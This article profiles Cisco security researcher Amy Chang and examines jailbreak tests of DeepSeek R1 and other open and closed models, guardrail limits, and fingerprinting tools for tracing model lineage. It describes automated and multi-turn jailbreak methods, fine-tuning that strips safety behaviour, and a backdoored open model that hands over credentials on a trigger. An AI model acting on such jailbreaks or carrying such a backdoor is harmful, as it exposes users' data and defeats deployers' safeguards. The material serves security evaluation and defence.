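# Amy Chang on the enterprise and national-security risks of open-weight and Chinese AI models

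## Amy Chang, open-weight models and the concerns about DeepSeek in 2025

Amy Chang leads AI threat intelligence and security research at Cisco, the US maker of networking and security equipment. Much of her recent work concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the most capable ones come from Chinese developers, and companies elsewhere have had to decide whether to use them. Chang advises those companies to test a model for the specific job and add their own safeguards before deploying it. She also advises them not to rely on the label "US" or "Chinese". In a 2026 Techstrong TV interview, *AI Model Provenance and the Limits of Country of Origin*, she called country of origin "a poor proxy for risk".

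The debate these arguments address grew quickly after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model called R1 in January 2025. Within weeks, several governments had restricted DeepSeek, Microsoft was offering R1 to its cloud customers, and a team at Cisco had published a test that the model failed every time.

### From China policy to AI security

Chang worked on China before she worked on AI. In *Warring State*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Chang (2014) argued that the Communist Party's wish to stay in power drives most of what China does in cyberspace. She counted industrial espionage against US companies among the results, so her later doubts about country labels do not come from a lenient view of Beijing. She also wrote that rival agencies were carrying out China's strategy in a disorganised way.

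Chang went from CNAS to Congress, where she was staff director of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific. She held the post from February 2015 to May 2016, according to The Org, and handled oversight and legislation on the region's political, security and economic affairs. From 2017 to 2021 she was an executive director for global cybersecurity operations at JPMorgan Chase, where she led teams in cyber threat intelligence, the study of who attacks an organisation, how and why. She has also served as an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, according to Middlebury's *Amy Chang* page. She teaches cybersecurity at Middlebury's Institute of International Studies alongside her job at Cisco.

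In 2024 she was a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank. In a podcast from that year, WE'RE IN!'s *Amy Chang on squaring cyber policy with real-world threats*, she objected to the picture of China as an impenetrable hacking machine. Leaked chat logs from i-Soon, a contractor that hacked for the Chinese state, showed her an ordinary workplace with office politics and complaints about pay. She thought it hard to measure objectively whether China was out-innovating the United States. These remarks concern hackers and research policy, and she was not yet talking about open-weight models. (R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, which a reader might take for her work, is by Haiman Wong.)

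Chang's years in threat intelligence show in her current work. She told an interviewer in TFiR's *How to Secure AI Agents, MCP Servers, and LLM Supply Chains* (2026) that attackers look for whatever is easy and works at scale, and seldom for the most inventive route. Her team therefore prioritizes common, easy attacks over exotic ones.

### What changes when a company downloads a model

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training, and the software that runs it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers send their text to servers run by the developer or a partner and get an answer back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Such a model isn't necessarily open-source, because the developer can still keep the training data and code private.

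In early 2025 this was becoming a practical choice for businesses. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations paper on policy for open-weight models, describes closed models pulling ahead and DeepSeek nearly catching up again within months with an update to R1.

A company that downloads the weights can keep its data on machines it controls. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own material. But it loses the developer's supervision. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can limit access to their models and watch for misuse as it happens, because every request passes through their systems. DeepSeek can't see what a downloaded copy of R1 is doing or switch it off.

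Further training can also undo a model's safety behaviour, such as its refusal to help with a cyberattack, because that behaviour was itself learned in training. Someone with bad intentions can do this deliberately, but a company can also do it by accident. In a March 2025 post on its first State of AI Security report, Cisco warned that many users do not know that fine-tuning can disrupt a model's alignment, meaning how closely it behaves as its makers intended. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts may make it better at reading contracts but also easier to misuse.

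That leaves much of the work to the deployer, the company or agency that uses the model. The deployer can add guardrails, controls that block or filter unwanted inputs and outputs. Refusals that a developer trains into the model also count as guardrails. The deployer can also red-team its own system, attacking it as an adversary would to find failures first. A common failure is the jailbreak, an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training is meant to refuse. In the Techstrong TV interview, Chang advises companies to red-team the particular use they plan, even if the developer calls the model secure, and especially if the model will interact with customers or handle sensitive documents.

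### The DeepSeek app and the DeepSeek weights

People who worried about "DeepSeek" in early 2025 could mean the chatbot app and hosted service, which DeepSeek ran, or the R1 weights, which anyone could run without DeepSeek's involvement.

Suppose an employee wants a summary of a confidential merger agreement.

If she pastes the document into the DeepSeek app, DeepSeek receives it. CSIS reported that the company's privacy policy places user data in China under Chinese law, which obliges companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. The document is also exposed to any weakness in DeepSeek's security. Brodsky wrote in *DeepSeek's rise prompts essential security dialogue*, an article for IBM, that the security firm Wiz found a significant vulnerability there and that DeepSeek closed it promptly once Wiz disclosed it.

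If she sends the agreement to a copy of R1 on a US cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure, Microsoft receives it and DeepSeek does not, because the model runs on Microsoft's machines. Her employer then depends on its contract with Microsoft, much as it would for a model from OpenAI. Chang treats this as an ordinary decision about risk. She told TFiR that a third party may handle the data sent through its interface, and that a company's governance, risk and compliance staff should decide whether to accept that or build something else.

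If she uses a copy of the model on her employer's own servers, no outside company receives the document, provided that nobody has connected the model to outside tools. A file of weights has no network connection, so data can leave only through the software around it. The employer then has to secure the servers, logs and access rights itself.

The choice of host therefore determines who the agreement is with, and a concerned legal department can do a good deal about that, but much less about how the model behaves. All three copies have the same original training, so a prompt that jailbreaks one may well jailbreak the others unless a host has added filters. The weights may also contain biases, which all three copies would share.

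CSIS conflated these issues. Its commentary states that anyone can download and modify the DeepSeek "application", but people could modify the model, not the app. It moves from jailbreaks to the privacy policy to Chinese espionage, then recommends that President Trump ban DeepSeek under the law Congress wrote for TikTok. That remedy fits an app that collects data but fits model weights poorly, because copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

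### Cisco's jailbreak test of DeepSeek R1

The test that CSIS and many news outlets relied on examined the model's behaviour, not where data goes. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues published it on Cisco's blog as *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. The post credits six researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that had become part of Cisco. Cisco's *Paul Kassianik* page lists it among his articles, dated 31 January 2025. The post does not credit Chang with any part in the work. Her connection to it came later, when she co-wrote the 2026 edition of the State of AI Security report; the 2025 edition had included the R1 test among Cisco's research.

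The researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They ran an automated jailbreaking program against each model, set to its least random mode so that others could reproduce the results. Software flagged the refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. Each model's score, called the attack success rate, was the share of the 50 requests for which the program found a jailbreak. The whole exercise cost less than $50.

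R1's attack success rate was 100 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, the other reasoning model in the test (a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers), had the lowest rate at 26 percent, and the rest fell between 36 and 96 percent, SecurityWeek reported. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, had the 96 percent rate. GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, also American, had a rate of 86 percent. CX Today was one of the few outlets to remark that DeepSeek had not done considerably worse than Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o.

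CSIS got this comparison backwards. It wrote that GPT-4o had blocked 86 percent of the harmful prompts, when 86 percent got through. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports the figure correctly but garbles the model's name. The 64 percent that CSIS gives for Google's Gemini looks like the same mistake. The reversed figures make R1 seem like the only vulnerable model among well-defended American ones. The correct figures show that at least two models resisted most attacks and several did not, and that the difference does not follow nationality or openness.

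R1 is clearly vulnerable to jailbreaking. The attacks succeeded on all fifty prompts, which is good evidence that the true success rate on this benchmark is above 90 percent, and Gizmodo reported that another security firm, Adversa AI, had also found the model very easy to jailbreak. But the gap between R1 and Llama is only two prompts, which could easily be chance. The score also measures only what a persistent automated attacker can get out of a bare model, not how often ordinary users would see harmful answers or how R1 would do behind a company's own guardrails.

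The post's explanation for R1's results is its weakest part. Singer and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) and step-by-step self-evaluation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". A reader offered a simpler explanation in the comments, that DeepSeek may just have put little effort into safety, and the team ran no experiment that could distinguish between the two. Their results also fit their own explanation poorly, since the other reasoning model resisted attacks best and Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1.

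Cisco also had a commercial interest. The post recommends that companies buy third-party guardrails and notes that its method resembles the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product. Days later, Cisco's chief product officer, Jeetu Patel, told a conference in Amsterdam that DeepSeek's arrival was a massive opportunity for the company in networking and security, according to ITPro's *Cisco wants to capitalize on the ‘DeepSeek effect’*. This interest doesn't make Cisco's numbers wrong, but it is a reason to seek results from other sources as well. Later in 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST, CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models' security shortcomings and censorship of answers could put application developers, consumers and national security at risk. That November, Cisco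 published a follow-up study of eight open-weight models, in which Chang did take part.

### First reactions from governments and companies

By the time of the CSIS commentary, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked the DeepSeek app or barred it from government devices because of how it handled data, and NASA and the US Navy had told their people not to use DeepSeek. The Navy's guidance extended to home computers, according to an interview in The Cipher Brief. Members of Congress began discussing a national ban almost immediately. In a June commentary, CNAS (2025) described policymakers as stuck, because banning every risky piece of Chinese technology would be expensive and impractical, while many proposals for making it safer were inadequate.

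Companies had more reason to distinguish between DeepSeek's app and its weights, because they wanted the savings. McCann (2025), in *Will Webex Integrate DeepSeek?*, reported that Microsoft put R1 on its Azure AI Foundry service within days. Cisco was not yet building DeepSeek into Webex, its meeting software. Kell (2025), in *CIOs are allured by DeepSeek’s promise of lower costs*, a Fortune report, found that many technology chiefs distinguished between an app that stores personal information in China and a model in an American cloud catalogue. Graeme Thompson of the data-management company Informatica liked the prospect of fine-tuning R1 on a firm's own data. Tiago Azevedo of the software company OutSystems planned to run the same checks on DeepSeek that he had used for OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

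Infosys, the Indian IT services company, ran its own tests. Its technology chief, Rafee Tarafdar, thought the reasoning model was very good, but he was not ready to use it because the tests had found problems with privacy violations and with how the system responded to fraud. This testing was close to the procedure Chang recommends, and it identified problems the company could try to fix before using the model.

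Carl Froggett, chief information officer at the security firm Deep Instinct, acknowledged that a company could host the model itself, but said the company still would not know how DeepSeek had trained the model or what biases the model had picked up. In the end, he told Kell, the buyer had to choose whether to trust Meta or Mistral, or "China and DeepSeek".

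## Tests of open and closed models, November 2025 to mid-2026

Cisco followed its DeepSeek R1 test with a much larger one, this time led by Chang. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models from American, Chinese and European developers. According to Cisco, the leading open-weight models had been downloaded about 400 million times by August 2025 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

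### Eight open-weight models

The team ran single-turn and multi-turn tests. In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one prompt and the attempt ends with the model's answer. In a multi-turn test, the attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the model's previous answers.

For the single-turn tests, the team gave each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private Cisco database. An attack succeeded if the model produced harmful content, revealed information it should have kept private or otherwise broke its restrictions. For the multi-turn tests, the team tried five strategies for each of 96 malicious goals, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, acted as the attacker and judged whether each attack had worked.

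| Model | Developer | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Multi-turn divided by single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
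| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

The averages were 13.11 percent for single prompts and 64.21 percent for conversations. VentureBeat reported a climb "from 13% to 92%", but that compares the average of all eight models on single prompts with only Mistral's result in conversations.

Chang and colleagues claim an increase of "2x to 10x", but their figures give a range of about 1.7x to 8.5x. The exaggeration is modest, though Cisco was still repeating it in 2026. A ratio is also an awkward measure here because it is largest for Phi-4, which had the joint lowest rate on single prompts.

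It is unclear how many conversations the multi-turn percentages are based on. The paper reports a total of 499 "across all models", or about 62 per model, but no whole number of successes out of 62 gives 86.18 or 92.78 percent. The 499 may instead be the number for each model, since 96 goals with five strategies each make 480 conversations. The 14-point gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS could be chance if there were only 62 conversations per model, but not if there were 499. The gap between Gemma and the top four models is too large to be chance in either case.

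Using GPT-3.5 Turbo both to generate the attacks and to grade the results is a more serious weakness, because the model can make the same mistake at both stages. Chang and colleagues write that this dual role made the assessment objective. They warn that the results may include false positives and false negatives, but unlike in the R1 test, they report no human check of the verdicts. Still, for seven of the eight models, the rate in conversation was at least four times the rate for single prompts. The judge would have to be wrong very often, and in one direction, to produce that gap.

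OpenAI reported refusal rates of 96.0 to 98.2 percent for GPT-OSS in its own jailbreak evaluation. Chang and colleagues call their results roughly consistent with those figures, which is fair for the single prompts. But four in ten attacks succeeded in conversation, which a customer who had read only OpenAI's numbers would not have expected.

### What some developers leave to the deployer

Chang and colleagues looked in the developers' own documents for reasons why some models held up better than others. Meta tells developers that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Mistral acknowledges that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not address safety or security in their technical reports, according to the team, while Google wrote of "rigorous safety protocols". Chang and colleagues infer that some labs' models gave way so often in conversation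 because those labs prioritize capability and leave safety to whoever deploys the model.

The four highest multi-turn rates belong to Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But the sample is only eight models, which differ in much more than their makers' priorities. Gemma 3 1B has one billion parameters, far fewer than the others. Among the four models whose names include a size, the multi-turn rate rises with size, from 1 billion to 20, 32 and 70 billion parameters. A very small model might fail to help an attacker only because it loses track of the conversation, and in these results that would look like good safety training. Gemma's rate on single prompts was above average, which is hard to reconcile with strong safeguards. Chang and colleagues list a comparison of large and small models from the same family as future work, but they needed that comparison before attributing Gemma's result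 to Google's priorities.

Their practical advice holds despite this objection, because a company that downloads Llama 3.3 gets a model on which 87 percent of these attacks succeeded, whatever the reason.

Chang and colleagues therefore want companies to find out what a developer prioritized before choosing a model, and then to test the model in its intended use, both before launch and as new weaknesses emerge. Suppose a retailer wants a chatbot that answers questions about orders. Its staff would attack the chatbot as a hostile customer might, for instance by trying to get someone else's address. They would add filters that reject off-topic requests and check answers before customers see them. They would let the chatbot look up an order but not issue a refund, because Chang and colleagues advise against letting a model's output drive other systems where a mistake could affect security. They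 would also keep logs and watch them for signs of an attack.

Microsoft and NVIDIA have since reached much the same view of who has to do this work. In joint guidance described in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), they warn that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise handle. NVIDIA sells the chips that such organisations need, so it has little reason to exaggerate the burden. The two companies also write that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk".

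It also identifies a limit to red-teaming. Tests of behaviour can show how a model acts but cannot establish what the file is or whether someone has tampered with it. Markovic cites an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model. The model handed over a project's credentials when a particular trigger appeared. The retailer's testers could attack such a model for weeks and find nothing wrong unless they happened on the trigger.

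Chang and her co-authors say they "do not discourage" further investment in open-weight models. They ask developers to make it harder for users to remove safety behaviour through fine-tuning, and deployers to understand the models they deploy. VentureBeat pointed out that Cisco publishes its own open-weight model, Foundation-Sec-8B, built for cybersecurity work.

### Whether added guardrails work

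The study offers the least evidence for the advice to buy guardrails. The team attacked the models directly and did not repeat the attacks with a guardrail in place, so the results show that these models need protection but not whether any product provides it.

Chang and colleagues cite a study by Milad Nasr and others that tested 12 defences for language models. Nasr and colleagues reported that simple attacks often had success rates near 0 percent, while attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Chang and colleagues take this as a reason to combine several kinds of defence, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust any vendor's guardrail until someone has tested it with persistent attacks.

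Cisco is one of those vendors. It ran the tests with AI Validation, part of its AI Defense product, and the paper recommends third-party guardrails, as the R1 post did. The disclaimer lists "the value of professional AI security solutions" among the things the findings should highlight.

The research and the product have since become more closely linked. In *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in November 2026 that the service would use an Anthropic model to help plan and carry out its test attacks. They argue that standard tests cannot fully cover the risks specific to one organisation's application. Chang has argued this since 2025, and the service now runs those specific tests and helps customers build guardrails against what they find. I think the argument is sound, because no public benchmark contains the retailer's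 refund rules. But the retailer could run such tests itself or hire another firm, and it should ask any guardrail seller, including Cisco, how the product performed against attackers who adapt.

Chang has become more direct about the limits of guardrails. In May 2026 she said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that "guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it", and that the base model sets the floor on what a finished system can achieve. When the Techstrong TV interviewer asked whether better guardrails would solve the problem, she said companies have to think beyond them. She advised companies to treat agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions, as they would an untrusted person, and to ask what controls they would put around that person. An action such as deleting an entire directory may be fine for one user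 but disastrous for another. She told TFiR that companies should define which behaviour they expect and allow, and then flag or stop an unauthorised action before it takes effect.

This is stronger advice than adding another filter, because it works even when nobody detects the attack. If the retailer's chatbot can read only the logged-in customer's orders, no jailbreak can get anyone else's address out of it. But an agent that can reach very little is not much use. Restrictions also don't control what the chatbot writes, so it could still insult a customer or give dangerous advice.

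### Fifteen closed models

The 2025 study included no closed models, so readers could easily take it as a verdict on open weights. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used 30,090 single prompts, or 2,006 per model, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Nine of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Developer | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Change in percentage points |
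|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
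| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12 and 17 percent.

Grok's multi-turn rate fell by about half when the testers switched on its reasoning mode. Conley and Chang want developers to document such effects, because customers who leave reasoning off may not know that this changes the model's security. Reasoning does not make models safe in general, since the most vulnerable and most resistant models in Cisco's earlier test were both reasoning models.

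All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation than on single prompts. This is the strangest result, because an attacker with several turns could always open with a prompt that works by itself, so extra turns cannot make the attacker weaker. The most likely explanation is that the two tests contained different attacks, and the single prompts happened to exploit the Nova models' weaknesses. The 2025 study also used different material for its two tests. In both studies, the gap between the two rates therefore reflects the choice of attacks as well as the extra turns, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

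The two studies' success rates can't be compared directly, because no model appears in both and their methods differed. The lowest multi-turn rate among the open-weight models was 25.86 percent, while eight of the 15 closed models had rates below 17 percent. For the first study, the team drew its single prompts at random from a database. For the second, Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The papers also describe their counting differently. Chang and colleagues counted conversations, whereas Conley and Chang counted attacks, with about 4.8 attacks to a conversation. A conversation in which one attack in five works could therefore be a complete success by the first method and a 20 percent success rate by the second. The papers may be using different words for the same unit, but this is unclear from the text.

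Testers also have to access closed models through a hosted service. In their discussion of Cisco's public ranking of models, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley acknowledge that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot switch off. A low rate for a closed model may therefore partly reflect its host's filters.

Every closed model in the second study was vulnerable to some of the attacks, and Grok without reasoning was vulnerable to most of them, so open-weight models are not the only ones that can be broken in conversation. Jain, Hartmann and Li independently found in *Adaptive Adversaries* that attacks on AI agents which almost never worked at the first attempt succeeded more often when the attacker could try again. These results don't show that open and closed models are equally vulnerable. Showing that would require testing both kinds under the same conditions.

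The closed-model results also weaken the 2025 explanation about developers' priorities. Chang and colleagues had cited Google's strong safety posture, based on Gemma, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro then showed the largest increase of all 15 closed models. OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.4 had about twice the multi-turn rate of its two smaller versions. In a Cisco blog post on the closed models, Conley and Chang write that the weakness is "not an artifact of open-weight alignment choices or capability-first development", but earlier in the post they report that labs that publicly emphasize capability tended to have wider gaps. These statements could both be true if priorities affect the size of the weakness but not whether it exists. Still, given Gemini's result, a buyer would do better to check the individual model's results than to rely on its maker's reputation.

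### Cisco's leaderboard and newer models

Developers have since released successors to many of the models in both studies. Results for current models are on Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard, a public ranking to which the company adds models as they appear. Chang told TFiR in mid-2026 that it covered about 100 models. She suggests using it to see which kinds of attack a model is prone to, and then choosing guardrails for those weaknesses. Cisco launched it in March 2026, when Anthropic's models held eight of the top ten places, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*. Cisco later used an Anthropic model in its own product, which buyers should know, though it is not evidence that the ranking was biased.

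The leaderboard's overall score gives equal weight to resistance to single-prompt attacks and resistance to multi-turn attacks, and it rates scores from 85 to 100 percent as "Excellent". By that formula, the figures in *Proprietary Problems* would give GPT-5.4 an "Excellent" score of about 86 percent, even though nearly a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. Conley and Chang warn against relying on a single headline number, and anyone deploying a chatbot would do better to also check the multi-turn rate in the detailed results.

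Sambamoorthy and colleagues tested the models without added guardrails and tell users to assess for themselves whether a model is adequate. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four newer closed models, and found that the cost varied more than a hundredfold.

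## Data governance, model lineage and country of origin in 2026

Besides testing a model, a company has to know who handles its data and whether it installed the model it meant to.

Chang leaves data governance to a company's governance, risk and compliance staff. In the TFiR interview she suggested that companies start by identifying where risk could enter their systems, as they already do in cybersecurity. She gave no rule for which data is too sensitive to send to another firm. A bank might share its marketing copy with a provider but not its loan files, and its compliance staff would have to decide about everything in between.

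Downloading a model avoids that exposure, but the company then has to know what it downloaded. In the same interview, Chang gave the example that a firm that thinks it has deployed Meta's Llama should check that it has. She also imagined a retailer's chatbot that starts giving customers Python code. The cause might be unsuitable training data or a missing guardrail, and a retailer with no record of the model's history would struggle to find out which.

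### Tools for tracing a model's history

In most environments, model files "bypass standard security controls and are implicitly trusted", according to Chang (2026) in *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, her slides for the Cisco Live conference in February. The slides give no figures to support "most", but this trust is risky because some model file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the file. A malware scanner can catch some of that code, but it can't establish whether a file labelled Llama contains a Llama model.

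On 30 April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for that second problem. It can compare two models or search a database of about 150 base models for the closest match to one. Cisco's launch post, which Chang co-wrote, compares the kit to a DNA test. The kit checks each model's architecture and vocabulary but relies mainly on five measurements of the weights. One measures how a model positions words relative to each other in its internal representation. According to Cisco, that pattern is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning.

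Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, and it misclassified four. In its launch post, Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes to a model's structure. But Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives the precision as 98.1 percent, so at least one error was a false match between unrelated models, which Cisco's explanation doesn't cover. Four errors is still a good result on a benchmark that included deliberately difficult pairs, though Cisco designed the benchmark.

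*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) provides independent evidence that such tests can work. Its test compares models using only their outputs, not their weights. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed. The largest model had four billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

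In Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution*, Aghaei, Chang and colleagues (2026) count two models as related only if a chain of derivation connects their trained weights. Fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation (training one model to imitate another) all count, but a shared architecture or shared training data does not. To establish a link, they require proof from the developer's documentation, a direct check of the weights or an authoritative outside analysis. When the evidence is ambiguous, they treat the models as unrelated, because a false accusation can start a licensing dispute. This default also protects a developer who hides a model's parent, at least until someone examines the weights.

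In July Cisco launched the AI Supply Chain Provenance Explorer, a public catalogue of almost 900 open models. An entry can include the provider's headquarters, the model's lineage, its licence and usage restrictions, and the results of a malware scan. Cisco's announcement, which Chang also co-wrote, says the lineage information draws on similarity scores. By the Constitution's standard, such scores can suggest a family link but do not prove one, so a buyer should investigate further before relying on it. Cisco does not guarantee that the entries are accurate or that a listed model is safe.

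### The Nemotron and Qwen study

In August, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used fingerprints to test what a country label leaves out. A fingerprint is a measured pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that allows comparison with other models. Chang and Ankit Garg of Cisco wrote the paper, *Models don't have passports*, with Manish Shah and Jonah Leshin of VAIL, which makes fingerprinting technology. They coined the term "provenance entanglement" to describe models whose technical ancestry and dependencies cross company and national borders.

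NVIDIA's Nemotron models provided a test case with a known answer, because NVIDIA's documentation identifies the weights from which each model started. Some started from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own weights. If ancestry leaves a lasting trace, the Nemotron models that started from Qwen should still resemble Qwen more than the others do.

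The team used two kinds of fingerprint. Cisco's came from the kit's five weight measurements. VAIL gave every model the same fixed input, recorded the raw scores each model uses to pick its next word, and reduced them to a short mathematical summary that it could compare between models. VAIL calls this a behavioural fingerprint, but it doesn't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests or censors political topics.

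For each Nemotron model, the researchers ranked the other models in a catalogue by similarity and took the closest as its neighbours. They used the nearest 15 in Cisco's catalogue of 184 models and the nearest 100 in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. They then calculated the enrichment:

enrichment = Qwen's share of the neighbours ÷ Qwen's share of the whole catalogue

An enrichment of 1 means that Qwen models appear among the neighbours as often as chance would predict. In Cisco's catalogue, Qwen models made up 20.9 percent of the neighbours of Qwen-based Nemotron models and 12.0 percent of the comparison pool, an enrichment of 1.74 (20.9 ÷ 12.0). That is about three Qwen models among 15 neighbours, compared with 1.8 expected by chance. In VAIL's catalogue, Qwen models made up 28.1 percent of the neighbours and 14.9 percent of the pool, an enrichment of 1.89.

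| Models examined | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Enrichment, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Enrichment, VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, from Qwen weights | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| Nemotron, from NVIDIA weights | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Nemotron, from Llama weights | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |
| All Nemotron | 15.3% | 1.27 | 21.7% | 1.46 |
| Google models | 9.7% | 0.81 | 14.9% | 1.00 |
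| Meta models | 3.6% | 0.30 | 2.2% | 0.15 |

Both methods put the three Nemotron groups in the expected order. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times and counted how often the ordering was at least as strong as the real one. Their p-values imply that this never happened in Cisco's catalogue and happened once in VAIL's. The researchers used Google and Meta as comparison families because none of their models has a documented Qwen parent, and neither family showed a surplus of Qwen neighbours. Those models could still share undisclosed data or teachers with Qwen.

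The result for all Nemotron models together is weaker. In Cisco's catalogue the enrichment was 1.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.56, which includes the value expected by chance. The pooled figure also depends on how many Nemotron models of each kind are in the catalogue, so the Qwen-based group is better evidence. However, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that several models in that group are variants from one series, so the 22 models in Cisco's group amount to fewer than 22 independent cases, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals indicate.

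The two methods give different results for the Nemotron models that started from NVIDIA's own weights. Cisco found Qwen models near them about as often as chance would predict, while VAIL found more than that. NVIDIA also trains models on text generated by Qwen models, which could make their outputs resemble Qwen's without any shared weights. The researchers mention this explanation but cannot tell whether the discrepancy comes from it or from differences between the catalogues or the methods.

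These averages are of little use for identifying a single model. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 percent both for the Nemotron models based on Qwen and for those based on NVIDIA's weights. In VAIL's, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. Crowding may partly explain this, because each Qwen-based Nemotron model in Cisco's catalogue has 21 siblings that could fill its 15 places. A company that suspects its model descends from Qwen should compare it directly with the likely parent, which the kit can do.

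### Matching the rule to the risk

Suppose a US bank is choosing between two models to run on its own servers. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B is labeled Chinese. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking is labeled American, but NVIDIA started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, according to its paper *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A rule against Chinese models would exclude the first and allow the second, and whether that makes sense depends on what the rule is meant to prevent.

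The risk that customer data could reach China, or that a Chinese court could compel someone to hand it over, depends on who has operational control, meaning who hosts the model, receives its data, and can update it or switch it off. The bank does all of this itself in both cases, so labeling a model Chinese overstates this risk.

If the concern is a flaw in Alibaba's original training, such as a bias or a hidden backdoor, the bank has to check the model's lineage and test for the flaw. NVIDIA's model could have inherited it along with the weights, a risk the label does not show. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted backdoors survived further training. They add that shared ancestry shows how a flaw could have been passed on but does not prove that it was.

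A government can reasonably base a rule on the publisher's home country if it wants to sanction a Chinese company or favour domestic suppliers. Chang and colleagues accept this but take no position on which restrictions governments should adopt.

They do propose better records, in the form of a model bill of materials. Software companies already use a similar document to list the components of a program. For a model, it would record:

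- the base models, and how the developer modified or merged them
- the main datasets, and any models that generated training data
- the teacher models, and the reward models that scored answers during training
- the licences, and anyone who still has access to the model or can update it.

For Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking, the bill of materials would list Qwen3-14B-Base as the base model. It would also list DeepSeek-R1-0528, which Wang and colleagues used to write all the answers to the coding questions in an early stage of training. R1 is harder to classify as an ancestor. Wang and colleagues call it the "teacher", and the Constitution counts formal distillation as ancestry but not training on another model's text alone. A bill of materials can record how R1 was used without settling that question. It can also list several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*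 (2026) criticises earlier lineage tests for looking for only one source, when a model can inherit from several through merging or repeated fine-tuning.

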